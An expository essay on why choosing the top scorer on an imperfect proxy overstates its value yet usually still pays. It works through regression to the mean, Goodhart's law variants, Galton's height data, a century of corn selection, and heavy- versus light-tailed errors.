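# Regression to the mean and tails coming apart: when selecting on an imperfect proxy still pays

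## Choosing by an imperfect measure

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to observe. Universities use exam results as a proxy for ability, employers use interviews as a proxy for later performance, and committees often judge scientists by their citation counts. When someone picks the highest scorer on a proxy, the pick usually turns out to be worse than its score suggests, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The pick is also rarely the best option available, an effect known as "tails coming apart". Neither effect means that the chooser would have done better to ignore the proxy or follow it less strictly. Whether that is ever true depends heavily on how the measurement errors behave.

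Suppose a research funder receives 1,000 proposals and has money for ten. The funder cares about the good that each project would do if it went ahead. Call this the true value, V. Nobody can observe V in advance, so the funder asks reviewers to rate the proposals and ranks them by the ratings. The rating is the score, U. The difference between the two is the error, X, so that

U = V + X.

On a scale where the average proposal is worth 50 points, one of the proposals is truly worth 58, but its reviewers happened to share the applicant's enthusiasms and scored it 70. Another is worth 66, and its reviewers scored it 66. The funder ranks the first proposal higher because its 12-point error is larger than the second's 8-point advantage in true value.

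Writing the score as V + X assumes almost nothing, because X is just the difference between the score and the value when both are in the same units. Much of the mathematics on this subject makes a stronger assumption, that the error is independent of the value. Knowing how good a project really is would then tell you nothing about how far, or in which direction, its reviewers will misjudge it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a large set of "proposals" much like the funder's (theirs may be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network) and assume independence in all but one part of their analysis. Real reviewers could easily violate this assumption, for instance if ambitious projects are harder to judge than routine ones.

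How well the score tracks the value depends on how much the errors vary compared with the values. The usual yardstick is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of an item from the average. Let the true values of the 1,000 proposals have an SD of 6 points and the errors an SD of 8. For independent quantities the squares of the SDs, called variances, add up, so the scores have a variance of 36 + 64 = 100 and an SD of 10. The correlation between score and value, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the two move in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. In this example it is 6/10, or 0.6. El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach it through the noise-to-signal ratio ε, whose square is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the value:

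ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

With ε² = 64/36, this again gives a correlation of 0.6. The square of the correlation, here 0.36, is the score's reliability, meaning that 36% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between projects and the other 64% from the reviewers' mistakes.

The funder can also choose more or less strictly. Funding ten proposals out of 1,000 keeps the top 1%, and funding one keeps the top 0.1%. Or the funder may always pick one winner, the "best of n", but invite more applications. Either way, the score needed to win changes. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 10 typically lies about 1.5 SDs above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.8. On the funder's scale those are scores of 65, 82 and 98. Raising the typical winning score from 82 to 98 therefore takes a thousand times as many applications.

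### Light and heavy tails

A winner with a score of 98 has a high value, a large error in its favour, or some of each. Which explanation is most likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often very large values and very large errors occur. Only the tail of favourable errors matters much to the funder, because proposals that reviewers badly underrate do not win.

Under an exponential distribution, the share of cases above a threshold falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the threshold rises by one SD. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, and light-tailed otherwise.

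The normal distribution has very light tails. About one case in 31,600 lies more than 4 SDs above the average, and about one in 3.5 million lies more than 5 SDs above it. So fewer than 1% of the cases above 4 SDs are also above 5 SDs (Thomas and Kwa, 2023, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*).

The Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe large fortunes, has a heavy tail. The chance of exceeding a level x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α sets how fast the tail thins out. With α = 3, about one case in 122 lies more than 4 SDs above the average and one in 198 lies more than 5 SDs above it, so the larger deviation is only 1.6 times rarer.

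| Distribution | Beyond 4 SDs | Beyond 5 SDs | Beyond 10 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (light) | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 10²³ |
| Exponential (the boundary, still light) | 1 in 148 | 1 in 403 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Pareto with α = 3 (heavy) | 1 in 122 | 1 in 198 | 1 in 1,050 |

The exponential and Pareto distributions look almost alike at 4 SDs, so a funder who had checked a few hundred old reviews against results would struggle to tell which one described the reviewers' errors. The two differ more further out, where the funder has little or no data, and strict selection picks from that range.

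The contrast between normal and Pareto errors is starker for the largest error in a pile of proposals. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), a paper on scientific reviewing, shows that the median largest of K Pareto draws is close to m(K/ln 2)^(1/α), where m is the smallest possible value and α the tail exponent. With α = 3, a thousandfold increase in the number of draws therefore makes the largest one ten times as large. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 11 SDs above the average, and the largest of a million about 129, compared with 3.2 and 4.8 for normal errors. A funder that opens its call to many more applicants will see slightly worse misjudgements when reviewers' errors are normal, but with Pareto errors it will see a proposal whose rating is almost entirely error.

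### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists ran into the trouble with proxies when central banks began to set monetary targets in the early 1970s. To control inflation, each bank targeted a measure of the money supply, and tended to choose the one whose past relation to national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for the purpose of control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

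Others made it a law. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote the version most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither sentence explains why the measure fails. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four ways this can happen, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more carefully.

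The *regressional* variant comes from measurement error alone. Selecting for a high score favors both high value and errors that raise the score, so the chosen option's value tends to be lower than its score. Garrabrant's example is basketball. Height correlates with ability and directly helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whom he puts at 6 feet 3 inches.

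In the *extremal* variant, the relation between score and value holds in the range where people have observed it but fails outside that range, and strong selection picks options from outside it. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to act on the proxy rather than only choose by it. The proxy and the value used to move together because of some causal link, but the intervention raises the proxy in a way that bypasses that link. For example, a teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the measure of learning without increasing what students have learned.

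In the *adversarial* variant, other people with their own aims learn which proxy the chooser relies on and inflate it, which destroys the correlation that made it useful. The stock example, which Manheim and Garrabrant note may be a legend, is a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, some people bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

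The discussion below concerns the regressional variant, which can occur without any change in the world, meddling or an opponent. Even if the funder's reviewers are honest and the applicants know nothing about the scoring, the winner will still tend to fall short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and Garrabrant himself traces that law mainly to the adversarial mechanism. As history this is mostly right, since Goodhart's story is mainly about people and banks reacting to a target. But the central banks also compared several measures and chose the one with the best record, which is exactly the kind of selection the regressional variant describes. The best record is likely to be partly luck, so the chosen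 measure can be expected to decline more than the others. Some of the collapse could have come from that choice, before anyone reacted to the target.

### More, no more, or less

Garrabrant considers the regressional variant "by far the most benign" of the four, and the hardest to avoid. He advises anyone who faces only this variant to keep choosing the highest-scoring option, because a lower-scoring one would be worse on average, even though the score overstates the value. Thomas and Kwa, who deal with the same variant, think the version of this story in which everything is normally distributed is "a little too rosy".

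Suppose the funder selects more strictly, either by funding one proposal instead of ten or by gathering 100,000 proposals instead of 1,000. Does the average true value per funded project rise, stay the same, or fall? This question is separate from whether the scores overstate the true values, which they will, and from whether they still rank the finalists well. In the example with normal distributions, the correlation between score and true value falls from 0.6 across all the proposals to about 0.23 within the top 1%, where the scores differ by only a few points. The scores are then a poor guide to ranking the ten finalists, but those finalists may still be much better than the other 990 proposals, and a short formula gives how much better.

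El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it does harm. Both can occur when errors are independent and no one games the measure, but pushing further can also keep helping. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of best-of-n selection, produced the whole range in simulations by changing the error distribution while keeping the true values within fixed bounds. With normal errors, the winner's average true value kept rising up to 512 candidates, the most tested. With errors from the Laplace distribution, an exponential curve mirrored around zero, the average did not fall, and theory predicts that it levels off. With strongly heavy-tailed errors, the average rose, peaked and then fell. In the largest drop, the winner ended up worse than a candidate drawn at random.

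The heavy-tailed downturn appeared at all six correlations simulated. A higher correlation moved the peak and made the downturn smaller, but did not remove it. So a funder who knows only that its reviewers' scores correlate with the truth at 0.6, or even 0.9, cannot tell whether a stricter cut-off will help.

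## Regression to the mean and what selection still gains

The statistical term "regression" comes from a study of family heights. The English scientist Francis Galton offered prizes for family records, and in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) he used them to compare the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples in all. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put men and women on one scale. He then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height, after checking that the difference between the parents' heights had little effect on their children's heights.

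The average height in this population was 68¼ inches. Tall couples had tall children, but a child's distance from that average, above or below, was on average only two-thirds of its parents' distance. A couple 3 inches above the average could expect children about 2 inches above it. Galton had already found the same pattern in sweet peas. Some years earlier he had sent friends around Britain packets of seeds, sorted into seven sizes, and measured the seeds they harvested. Each extra unit of diameter in the parent seed brought only a third of a unit in the offspring.

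His explanation was biological. He argued that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who are so numerous and varied that together they are average. He compared this to adding a fixed share of water to wine, which weakens strong and weak wines in the same proportion. He concluded that heredity itself draws exceptional families back toward the average.

The pattern also holds in reverse. When Galton grouped the children by height and looked up their parents, the parents of tall children were even closer to average, at one-third of the child's distance from it. Dilution cannot explain this, because children do not pass their height on to their parents. Galton gave a better explanation in the same paper: people near the average vastly outnumber people far from it, so an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusually tall son of parents of roughly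 average height than the typical son of very tall parents.

This counting argument works in any direction. Krashniak and Lamm report in *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem* that Galton also found the pattern between brothers, who do not inherit from each other. Following the historian Stephen Stigler, they say he concluded that regression is a statistical effect, not a biological one. Other historians doubt that he ever gave up the biological explanation, and his 1886 paper does include both the wine analogy and the counting argument.

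It still looked odd that a single table gave two slopes, two-thirds and one-third. The statistician Karl Pearson explained this in his biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. A mid-parent is an average of two people, so mid-parent heights vary less than individual heights, by a factor of √2, and an inch is a larger deviation for a mid-parent than for a child. If each is measured in its own standard deviations, both slopes equal about 0.47, the correlation between mid-parent and child heights.

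### Why nothing is pulling

Heights stay as varied from one generation to the next, even though children's heights regress toward the mean. Galton compared regression to a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches, but a real force drawing families toward 68¼ inches would make heights bunch together over the generations. In his data, half of the population stood within 1.7 inches of the average, and half of the mid-parents within about 1.2 inches. The averages of the children's groups were two-thirds as spread out as the mid-parents, which gives 0.8 inches. But children of equally tall parents also differ from one another, and half of them fell within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. Independent spreads add as squares, and 0.8² + 1.5² is almost exactly 1.7², so the two spreads together match that of the whole population.

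Stigler (2010), in *Darwin, Galton and the Statistical Enlightenment*, credits Galton with explaining how offspring can keep varying around their parents without the species becoming more varied with each generation, a puzzle in Darwin's theory. Krashniak and Lamm object to Stigler's further claim that the solution is purely mathematical. Philosophers have had a similar argument about regression in general. Marc Lange holds that a set of causal histories could in principle explain the same facts, and Witteveen (2019), in *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy*, replies that this misunderstands what a statistical explanation is. Anyone choosing by a proxy only needs to know that mathematics guarantees a slope, in standard deviations, below 1 whenever the correlation is imperfect. Explaining why the correlation for height was 0.47, rather than 0.2 or 0.9, requires facts about heredity.

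In the 1930s the economist Horace Secrist published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, a long study of profit and expense ratios in which the best and worst firms drifted toward the middle. Harold Hotelling (1934) pointed out in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* that this had to happen mathematically and did not need a long study to prove. Suppose the spread across all firms stays the same, and a firm's results in two successive years have correlation r. If we group the firms by this year's result, the variance between the groups' averages next year will be r² times what it is now. With r = 0.7 the variance roughly halves, although firms as a whole are no more alike than before.

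A winning proposal's true value is the same before and after the research funder selects it, but its score was too high. If the funder sent an unchanged proposal with a score of 82 to a fresh panel whose errors were independent of the first panel's, the new score would be lower on average.

### One line, two coefficients

How much lower depends on the correlation. We measure V and U as differences from their averages, so that both average zero. We also assume they are jointly normal, meaning that any weighted sum of the two is normal. This holds when V and X are independent and each is normal.

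Start by splitting the true value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder W:

V = bU + W.

Any b would do, but one choice leaves W uncorrelated with U. It is the covariance of V and U (the average of their product, when both average zero) divided by the variance of U. Since the covariance equals ρ times the two standard deviations, σ_V and σ_U,

b = Cov(V, U) / Var(U) = ρ × σ_V / σ_U.

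Between jointly normal quantities, zero correlation means full independence. So knowing the score tells the funder nothing about W, whose average stays at zero whatever the score is. The average true value among all options with score u is therefore

E[V | U = u] = b × u.

Here the average value at each score lies on a straight line through the overall average. Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes this step as a shear. The cloud of points is tilted until score and value are uncorrelated, where the average value is the same at every score, and then tilted back.

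Dividing both sides by the standard deviations gives the version that most textbooks print:

E[V | U = u] / σ_V = ρ × (u / σ_U).

An option 3 SDs above the average on the score is, on average, 3ρ SDs above it on true value.

The other version needs the independent error. If U = V + X and X is independent of V, then the covariance of V and U is just the variance of V, and

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = ρ².

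In the score's own units, the expected true value is ρ² times the score. The two versions agree because, with independent errors, the SD of the true values is ρ times the SD of the scores, and the second factor of ρ converts between these scales.

Both coefficients are in use because people work in different units. Psychologists comparing a test score with job performance have no common unit, so they standardise both and quote ρ. A funder whose reviewers estimate the value itself, in points or in money, needs ρ². With the funder's figures (an SD of 6 for true values and 10 for scores, so ρ = 0.6), a score of 82 is 32 points above the average of 50. The right estimate of the true value is 50 + 0.36 × 32, or about 61.5. Multiplying the 32 points by 0.6 gives about 69, which is too high, and multiplying the standardised score by 0.36 before converting back to points gives about 57, which is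 too low.

Galton's slope of two-thirds comes from the general formula, which multiplies the correlation ρ by the ratio of the standard deviations. The correlation between mid-parents' and children's heights was 0.47, and the standard deviation was √2 times as large for children as for mid-parents, so the slope was 0.47 × 1.41, or about two-thirds. It differs from ρ because the standard deviations differ, and from ρ² because a mid-parent's height is not the child's height plus independent noise.

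Individual cases scatter around the line. Pearson gives the SD of that scatter as σ_V√(1 − ρ²), or 4.8 points for the funder, so a project expected to be worth 61.5 could easily be worth 57 or 66. The scatter is equally wide at every score.

Galton noticed that lines drawn through equal counts in his table formed ellipses, and J. Hamilton Dickson, a Cambridge mathematician, confirmed it from theory. If score is on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical, the expected value at each score lies on the line through the ellipses' leftmost and rightmost points. This line is flatter than the ellipses' long axis, which is easily mistaken for it. If the value V and the error X have equal variances, the correct line rises by 0.5 for each unit of score and the long axis by 0.62.

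### The best of ten, a thousand and a million

For example, if V and X both have variance 1, then U has variance 2 and an SD of 1.41, the correlation between U and V is 0.71, and the reliability is one half. The last column of the table shows the average highest of n normal draws, in SDs. Multiplying it by 1.41 gives the winner's average score, and halving that gives the winner's average true value. We can halve the average score directly because the expected true value is a linear function of the score.

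| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value under perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winner's score is double its expected true value at every pool size, so anyone who takes the scores at face value will be disappointed. But the winner's expected true value still rises as the pool grows. A candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, and the winner out of a million is worth more than three times as much as the winner out of ten.

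Compared with perfect selection, the chooser loses 0.45 with ten candidates, 0.95 with a thousand and 1.42 with a million. The loss is always 29% of the achievable gain, but its absolute size increases without limit as the number of candidates grows. A claim that the losses from a noisy proxy are "bounded" is therefore true of the proportional loss but not the absolute loss.

Going from ten candidates to a thousand adds 1.20 to the winner's true value, while going from a thousand to a million adds 1.15 and requires far more scoring. Measuring candidates more accurately often takes less work than adding more of them. Suppose the chooser scores each of a thousand candidates twice, with independent errors, and averages the two scores. This halves the error variance, raising the correlation to 0.82 and the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.65. With single scores, the chooser would need roughly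 6,500 candidates to get the same result.

The ten winners out of 1,000 have an average score of around 77, so by the formula their average true value is close to 60, compared with 50 for the whole pile. A funder who could see true values would pick ten that average about 66. Selecting on scores therefore gives the funder more than half of the gain that perfect selection would give over picking at random.

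### A century of corn

Breeders use the same result under another name, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S.

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the selected parents exceed the average of their generation. R is the response, the amount by which their offspring exceed that average. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on. Each term matches one in the funder's formula. The measured trait is the score, the part that parents pass on is the true value, the effect of soil and weather is the error, and h² is the reliability ρ². If the heritability is 0.5 and a breeder plants only ears with 2 percentage points more oil than average, the next crop should have 1 point more.

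Breeders at the University of Illinois have been putting this calculation into practice with corn since 1896. Dudley (2007) tells the history in *From Means to QTL*. C. G. Hopkins divided one variety, Burr's White, into four strains and selected one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. Every generation, he and his successors analysed individual ears and took seed from about one in five. By 2005 the high-oil strain had been through 106 generations.

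The founding corn contained about 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein. A century later, in trials that grew different generations side by side, the high-oil strain contained 22.4% oil and the high-protein strain 26.9% protein. The low-oil strain ended at around 1% oil and the low-protein strain at around 4% protein, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. By generation 61, the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains was already 34 times the original spread between ears, and both strains were outside the range found in unselected corn.

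The high-oil strain kept gaining at a fairly steady rate, 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 from the 59th to the 100th. The low-oil strain began almost as fast, losing 0.21 points per generation, but from generation 59 to 88 its change was too small to tell from zero. Neither low strain made any progress after generation 76.

The low strains hit lower limits. Oil content cannot fall below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein strain had reached the least protein a viable seed can have. The response to selection flattened because the true values could fall no further, not because of measurement error.

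The high-oil strain gained steadily even though the coefficient fell sharply. Dudley puts the realized heritability, the ratio of the response to the selection differential (how far the selected ears exceeded their generation's average), at 0.50 in the first nine generations for both oil strains and at 0.08 from generation 59 to 88. The high-oil strain kept gaining because its ears also became more varied, so the best fifth stood further above the average. Dividing the gain by the heritability gives a selection differential of very roughly 2 percentage points in the later period, compared with about 0.4 at the start.

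The strains kept useful variation long after most people would have expected it to run out, even though the calculated inbreeding was above 0.8 in all four by generation 70. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection after generation 48, most of the strains began to move back, so they still had variation to select on. The variation probably lasted because a great many genes each affect oil content slightly. A cross between the high and low strains revealed at least 50 contributing regions of the genome, none of which accounted for more than 2% of the difference, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*.

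The breeder's equation predicted these gains quite well one generation at a time. At generation 65, researchers estimated the genetic variance in each strain with a separate breeding design and used those estimates to predict the gain from a single round of selection. In all four strains, the prediction was similar to the average gain per generation over the previous 65.

Realized heritability predicted responses poorly over longer periods. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) used the heritability realized in each decade of selection to predict the next decade, over the first 61 generations. Of 24 predictions, 14 were significantly too high, 5 were significantly too low and 5 were reasonably accurate. Some early predictions for the low-oil strain, if extended, would have had its oil content reach zero within 10 to 20 generations.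 Extending the trend was no better, as only two or three of the 12 forecasts that earlier researchers had made that way came true. The high-protein strain stalled at around generation 38 and seemed to decline for a decade. After a forecast that it would stay level, its protein content rose by more than 3 percentage points.

Leng's predictions failed for the reason the geneticist Douglas Falconer had already given. The equation is strictly valid only from one generation to the next, because selection changes both the heritability and the spread. Almost all the oil in a kernel is in its germ, so Leng got better predictions by projecting the germ's size and oil content separately from generation 40 to generation 60. For the high-oil strain, this method predicted 14.9% oil and the equation predicted 17.2%, while the actual figure was 14.8%.

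So over ten generations, the equation predicted the direction of the gains fairly well but their size poorly. That is encouraging for a chooser who, like the funder, makes one pass over a fixed pool, because one pass corresponds to one generation. Choosers who build each round's candidates from the previous round's winners can expect the coefficient to drift, and in Leng's data it mostly drifted toward smaller gains than predicted.

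The high-oil strain's starch content also fell from 43.5% to 33.6% between generations 65 and 100, as its oil content rose from 16.1% to 22.4%. A breeder who used oil content as a proxy for good all-round grain would have had reason to stop much earlier.

### Test scores at the top of the range

Oil content has well-behaved errors, and the breeders could measure their results. Human ability is a harder case because many people suspect that the line relating it to performance flattens at the top. Psychologists call the idea that extra ability stops improving performance above some threshold the "good-enough" hypothesis. Under the rival "more-is-better" hypothesis, performance keeps rising with ability. Stricter selection still helps if the line bends but keeps rising, though it gains less than it would if the line were straight.

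In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) tested the two hypotheses against each other because earlier research supporting a straight line had not been sensitive enough to detect a departure from it at the very top. They used four large data sets. One covered the SAT admissions test scores and first-year grades of more than 150,000 students who entered 110 American colleges in 2006. Another covered more than 5,000 US Army recruits who took the Army's aptitude battery and were later rated on how well they did their jobs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* describes the other two as linking tests taken in high school to college grades.

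In every case, higher scores went with better performance throughout the range. The relation was also commonly stronger at the top than at the bottom, the reverse of what the good-enough hypothesis predicts. College data probably understate the slope, because admissions offices tend to take low scorers who have something else in their favour, which narrows the gap in grades.

Other work mostly agrees. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* (2024) cites research in which grades kept rising with ability even among the most able 1%. A meta-analysis cited in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (2023) found curved relations between ability and job performance in only 5–6% of studies, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK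 doctors are predicted by poor performance* compared doctors' professional exam results with later disciplinary sanctions. Each step down in exam performance multiplied the odds of a sanction by the same factor, across the whole range.

That last result is a straight line in log odds, so each step up in exam performance cuts the odds of being sanctioned by the same proportion. Among the best performers, sanctions are already rare, so a further step prevents very few sanctions. A higher mark is still better there, but a hospital choosing between two excellent candidates gains almost nothing on this measure by picking the better scorer.

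The case for a real downturn, where too much of a trait does harm, is strongest for personality. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* points out that for traits with two opposite poles, such as introversion and extroversion, the healthy level is plausibly in the middle and both extremes are bad. The relation between such a trait and ability would then be an inverted U. An employer who hired the most extroverted of a thousand applicants could well do worse than one who hired the most extroverted of ten. This is a good argument, though it rests on how such traits work and not on a measured curve. Unlike the failure in the derivation above, this one can happen even if the employer measures extroversion perfectly. The mistake is treating a trait with a best level as if more were always better, an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

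Relationships within academic ability can also be curved. Some researchers suspect that very hard quantitative courses require a minimum level of ability, below which students do poorly however good their grades are elsewhere. The 2024 paper on such courses lists only two earlier studies of the effect, both preliminary. A threshold of that kind would make the line steeper in the middle and would not be a reason to select less strictly. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* notes that researchers on school performance have almost always fitted straight lines and correlations, so much of this literature assumes a straight-line relationship without testing it.

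Arneson, Sackett and Beatty's SAT data also can't show whether the best student in a million would still be on the regression line. The top 1% of their sample is some 1,500 students, enough for a reliable average, but the SAT has a maximum score and cannot distinguish between the students who reach it.

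## Why the top scorer is seldom the best and is usually overrated

In fields with no maximum score, the leaders on a good predictor are usually not the leaders on the outcome it predicts. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), posted on the online forum LessWrong under the pen name Thrasymachus, gave this pattern its common name. The essay's first example is height in basketball. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the league. The players with the fastest recorded tennis serves were not the best players of their time. The highest earners tend to be perhaps 3 to 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, but their wealth is much further above average on the same scale.

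Lewis first considered whether there can be too much of a good thing, as very tall players may lose agility. He guessed that such trade-offs are common, but thought the pattern too widespread for them to explain all of it. One of his scatter plots compared the speed of baseball pitches as they left the pitcher's hand with their speed as they crossed the plate. The two speeds were closely correlated, but the fastest pitches at one point were not the fastest at the other. A trade-off is an implausible explanation here, because throwing a ball faster does not make it arrive more slowly.

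Lewis's explanation was geometric. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities usually forms an ellipse, like those in Galton's table, and an ellipse has no corner at the top right. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the ellipse extends to 3 SDs in each direction. Its rightmost point, the highest on the predictor, is only 1.8 SDs above average on the outcome, and its topmost point, the highest on the outcome, is only 1.8 SDs above average on the predictor. He added that this effect appears only when the sample is large enough to fill in the bulges between those two points, and that a tighter correlation needs a larger sample.

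### Ten people at +4

Lewis also gave a toy model without geometry. In it, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed, each with an SD of 1. The model has no trade-offs, so more intelligence always increases wealth.

Ten people who are 4 SDs above average in intelligence are, as a group, average in conscientiousness. The most conscientious of the ten is typically about 1.5 SDs above average, so that person's two scores add up to 5.5. A population with ten people at that level of intelligence has about 430 who are at least 3 SDs above average (Lewis said about 500). The most conscientious of the 430 is typically about 3 SDs above average, for a total of 6.0. The table extends this calculation to lower levels of intelligence, treating everyone above a level as if they were exactly at it.

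| Intelligence | People at or above it | Highest conscientiousness among them | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| +3 | 430 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| +2 | 7,200 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| +1 | 50,000 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

The whole population would be about 316,000 people. The richest person would have a total of around 6.5, somewhat higher than any row of the table because the table rounds everyone down. On average, half of that total would come from each trait, so the richest person's intelligence would be around 3.3 SDs above the mean, and about 170 people would be smarter.

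Lewis also gave a figure for the size of the effect, but it is wrong. He wrote that if R² is 0.5, someone 4 SDs above average on the predictor should be only 2 SDs above average on the outcome. The expected outcome in SDs is the predictor score multiplied by the correlation, and R² is the square of the correlation. An R² of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, so the expected outcome is 2.8 SDs above average. It would be 2 SDs if the correlation were 0.5, which means an R² of 0.25.

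This holds in his own toy model, where intelligence explains half the variance in wealth, so R² is 0.5. A person at +4 in intelligence has an expected total of 4, and since totals have an SD of 1.41, that is 2.8 SDs above the average. An outcome at +2.8 is about ten times as rare as one at +2, so Lewis overstated how quickly the tails separate, though his explanation of why they separate still holds. A reader identified the mistake years later in a comment on Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023).

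### A long shot on rank and the best bet on value

In Lewis's model, the top scorer is seldom the best but is still a good choice, because expected value rises with the score. The average person at +4 intelligence is a full point richer than the average person at +3, even though the richest person probably scores below +4.

Lewis warned people looking for the most effective charities that even a very good assessment would probably not put the best one first. But he added that nobody knows which of the lower-ranked charities is better, so "your best bet remains your estimate".

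Suppose the research funder's two highest-rated proposals score 82 and 80. With a reliability of 0.36, their expected true values differ by only 0.7 points, and each true value varies around its expectation with an SD of 4.8. The higher-rated proposal therefore has about a 54% chance of being better than the other. It is more likely than any other single proposal to be the best of the thousand, but the best one is much more likely to be among the other 999.

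Both claims become stronger as the pool grows. The next table uses the funder's correlation of 0.6 and normal distributions.

| Candidates | Winner's expected true value, in points | Typical rank of the winner by true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.5 | 2nd |
| 1,000 | 61.7 | 26th |
| 1,000,000 | 67.5 | about 1,750th |

The winner out of a million is nearly 6 points better than the winner out of a thousand from a pool of the same quality, even though about 1,700 of its rivals are better still. It is in the top 0.2% of its pool, while the winner out of a thousand is in the top 2.6%.

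Lewis thought his observation had limited practical relevance, apart from making people less sure of themselves. That seems a little modest, because it is useful to anyone who can choose more than one option or measure again. As he noted, a donor who doubts that the top-ranked charity is the best has a reason to start funding the second sooner. A funder who can pay for another round of review should spend the money on the leading proposals, because the best one is probably among the high scorers but not the highest.

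The rank effect can also mislead anyone who studies only winners. A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that the points in the top right corner of a scatter plot, taken alone, can slope downward even when the whole plot slopes upward, an effect called Berkson's paradox. In the toy model, people just rich enough to count as rich needed a certain total, so the less intelligent among them must be more conscientious. The commenter gave the example of SAT math and verbal scores, which rise together across all students but can run in opposite directions within one college, because a college tends to admit students with similar totals. A scout who found that height barely predicts success among NBA players would be wrong to conclude that height does not matter when recruiting from the general population.

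### When the tails stay together

When score and true value are jointly normal with a correlation below 1, the share of top scorers who also rank at the top by true value shrinks toward zero as the cutoff gets stricter. Statisticians call this asymptotic independence. With a correlation of 0.6, about 39% of the candidates in the top tenth by score are also in the top tenth by true value. The share is about 19% for the top 1%, about 9% for the top 0.1%, and about 1.4% for the top one in a million.

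An extreme score is still evidence of value, although the term "tails coming apart" suggests otherwise. If score and value were unrelated, a candidate in the top millionth by score would have a one-in-a-million chance of being in the top millionth by value. The actual chance of 1.4% is about 14,000 times higher.

When traits are normally distributed, the person who leads on one trait seldom has the highest total, because normal tails thin out ever faster. One trait at +6.5 is so much rarer than two at +3.3 that nearly everyone with a huge total is strong on both. Heavy tails reverse this. If one very large value is more common than two fairly large ones, a huge total usually comes from a single trait, and whoever leads on that trait usually leads on the total as well.

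A commenter on Lewis's essay wrote a short simulation in which the highest predictor was an excellent guide to the highest outcome. The commenter drew 1,000 predictor values from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier than those of any Pareto distribution with an exponent above 1, and added normal noise with an SD of 1 to get the outcome. Lewis ran the code, saw an almost perfectly straight line, and replied that the predictor varied far more than the noise. The largest of 1,000 Cauchy draws is typically around 460 and the second largest around 190, so noise of about 1 has practically no chance of swapping them.

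*Tail Dependence of OLS* (Oorschot and Zhou, 2022) proves a related result about regression estimates. If the errors in the data are heavy-tailed, the estimated coefficients tend to be extreme together, because each is a weighted sum of the same errors and one very large error moves them all.

*Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, adds a cause that Lewis's model leaves out. Success in one field can create opportunities in another, as when a famous athlete is offered film roles. More people can then reach the elite in several fields than would if traits were independent, and correlations measured on ordinary people understate how often extremes occur together. The post argues that only the causal structure of a process can settle whether its tails come apart, which has to be worked out case by case.

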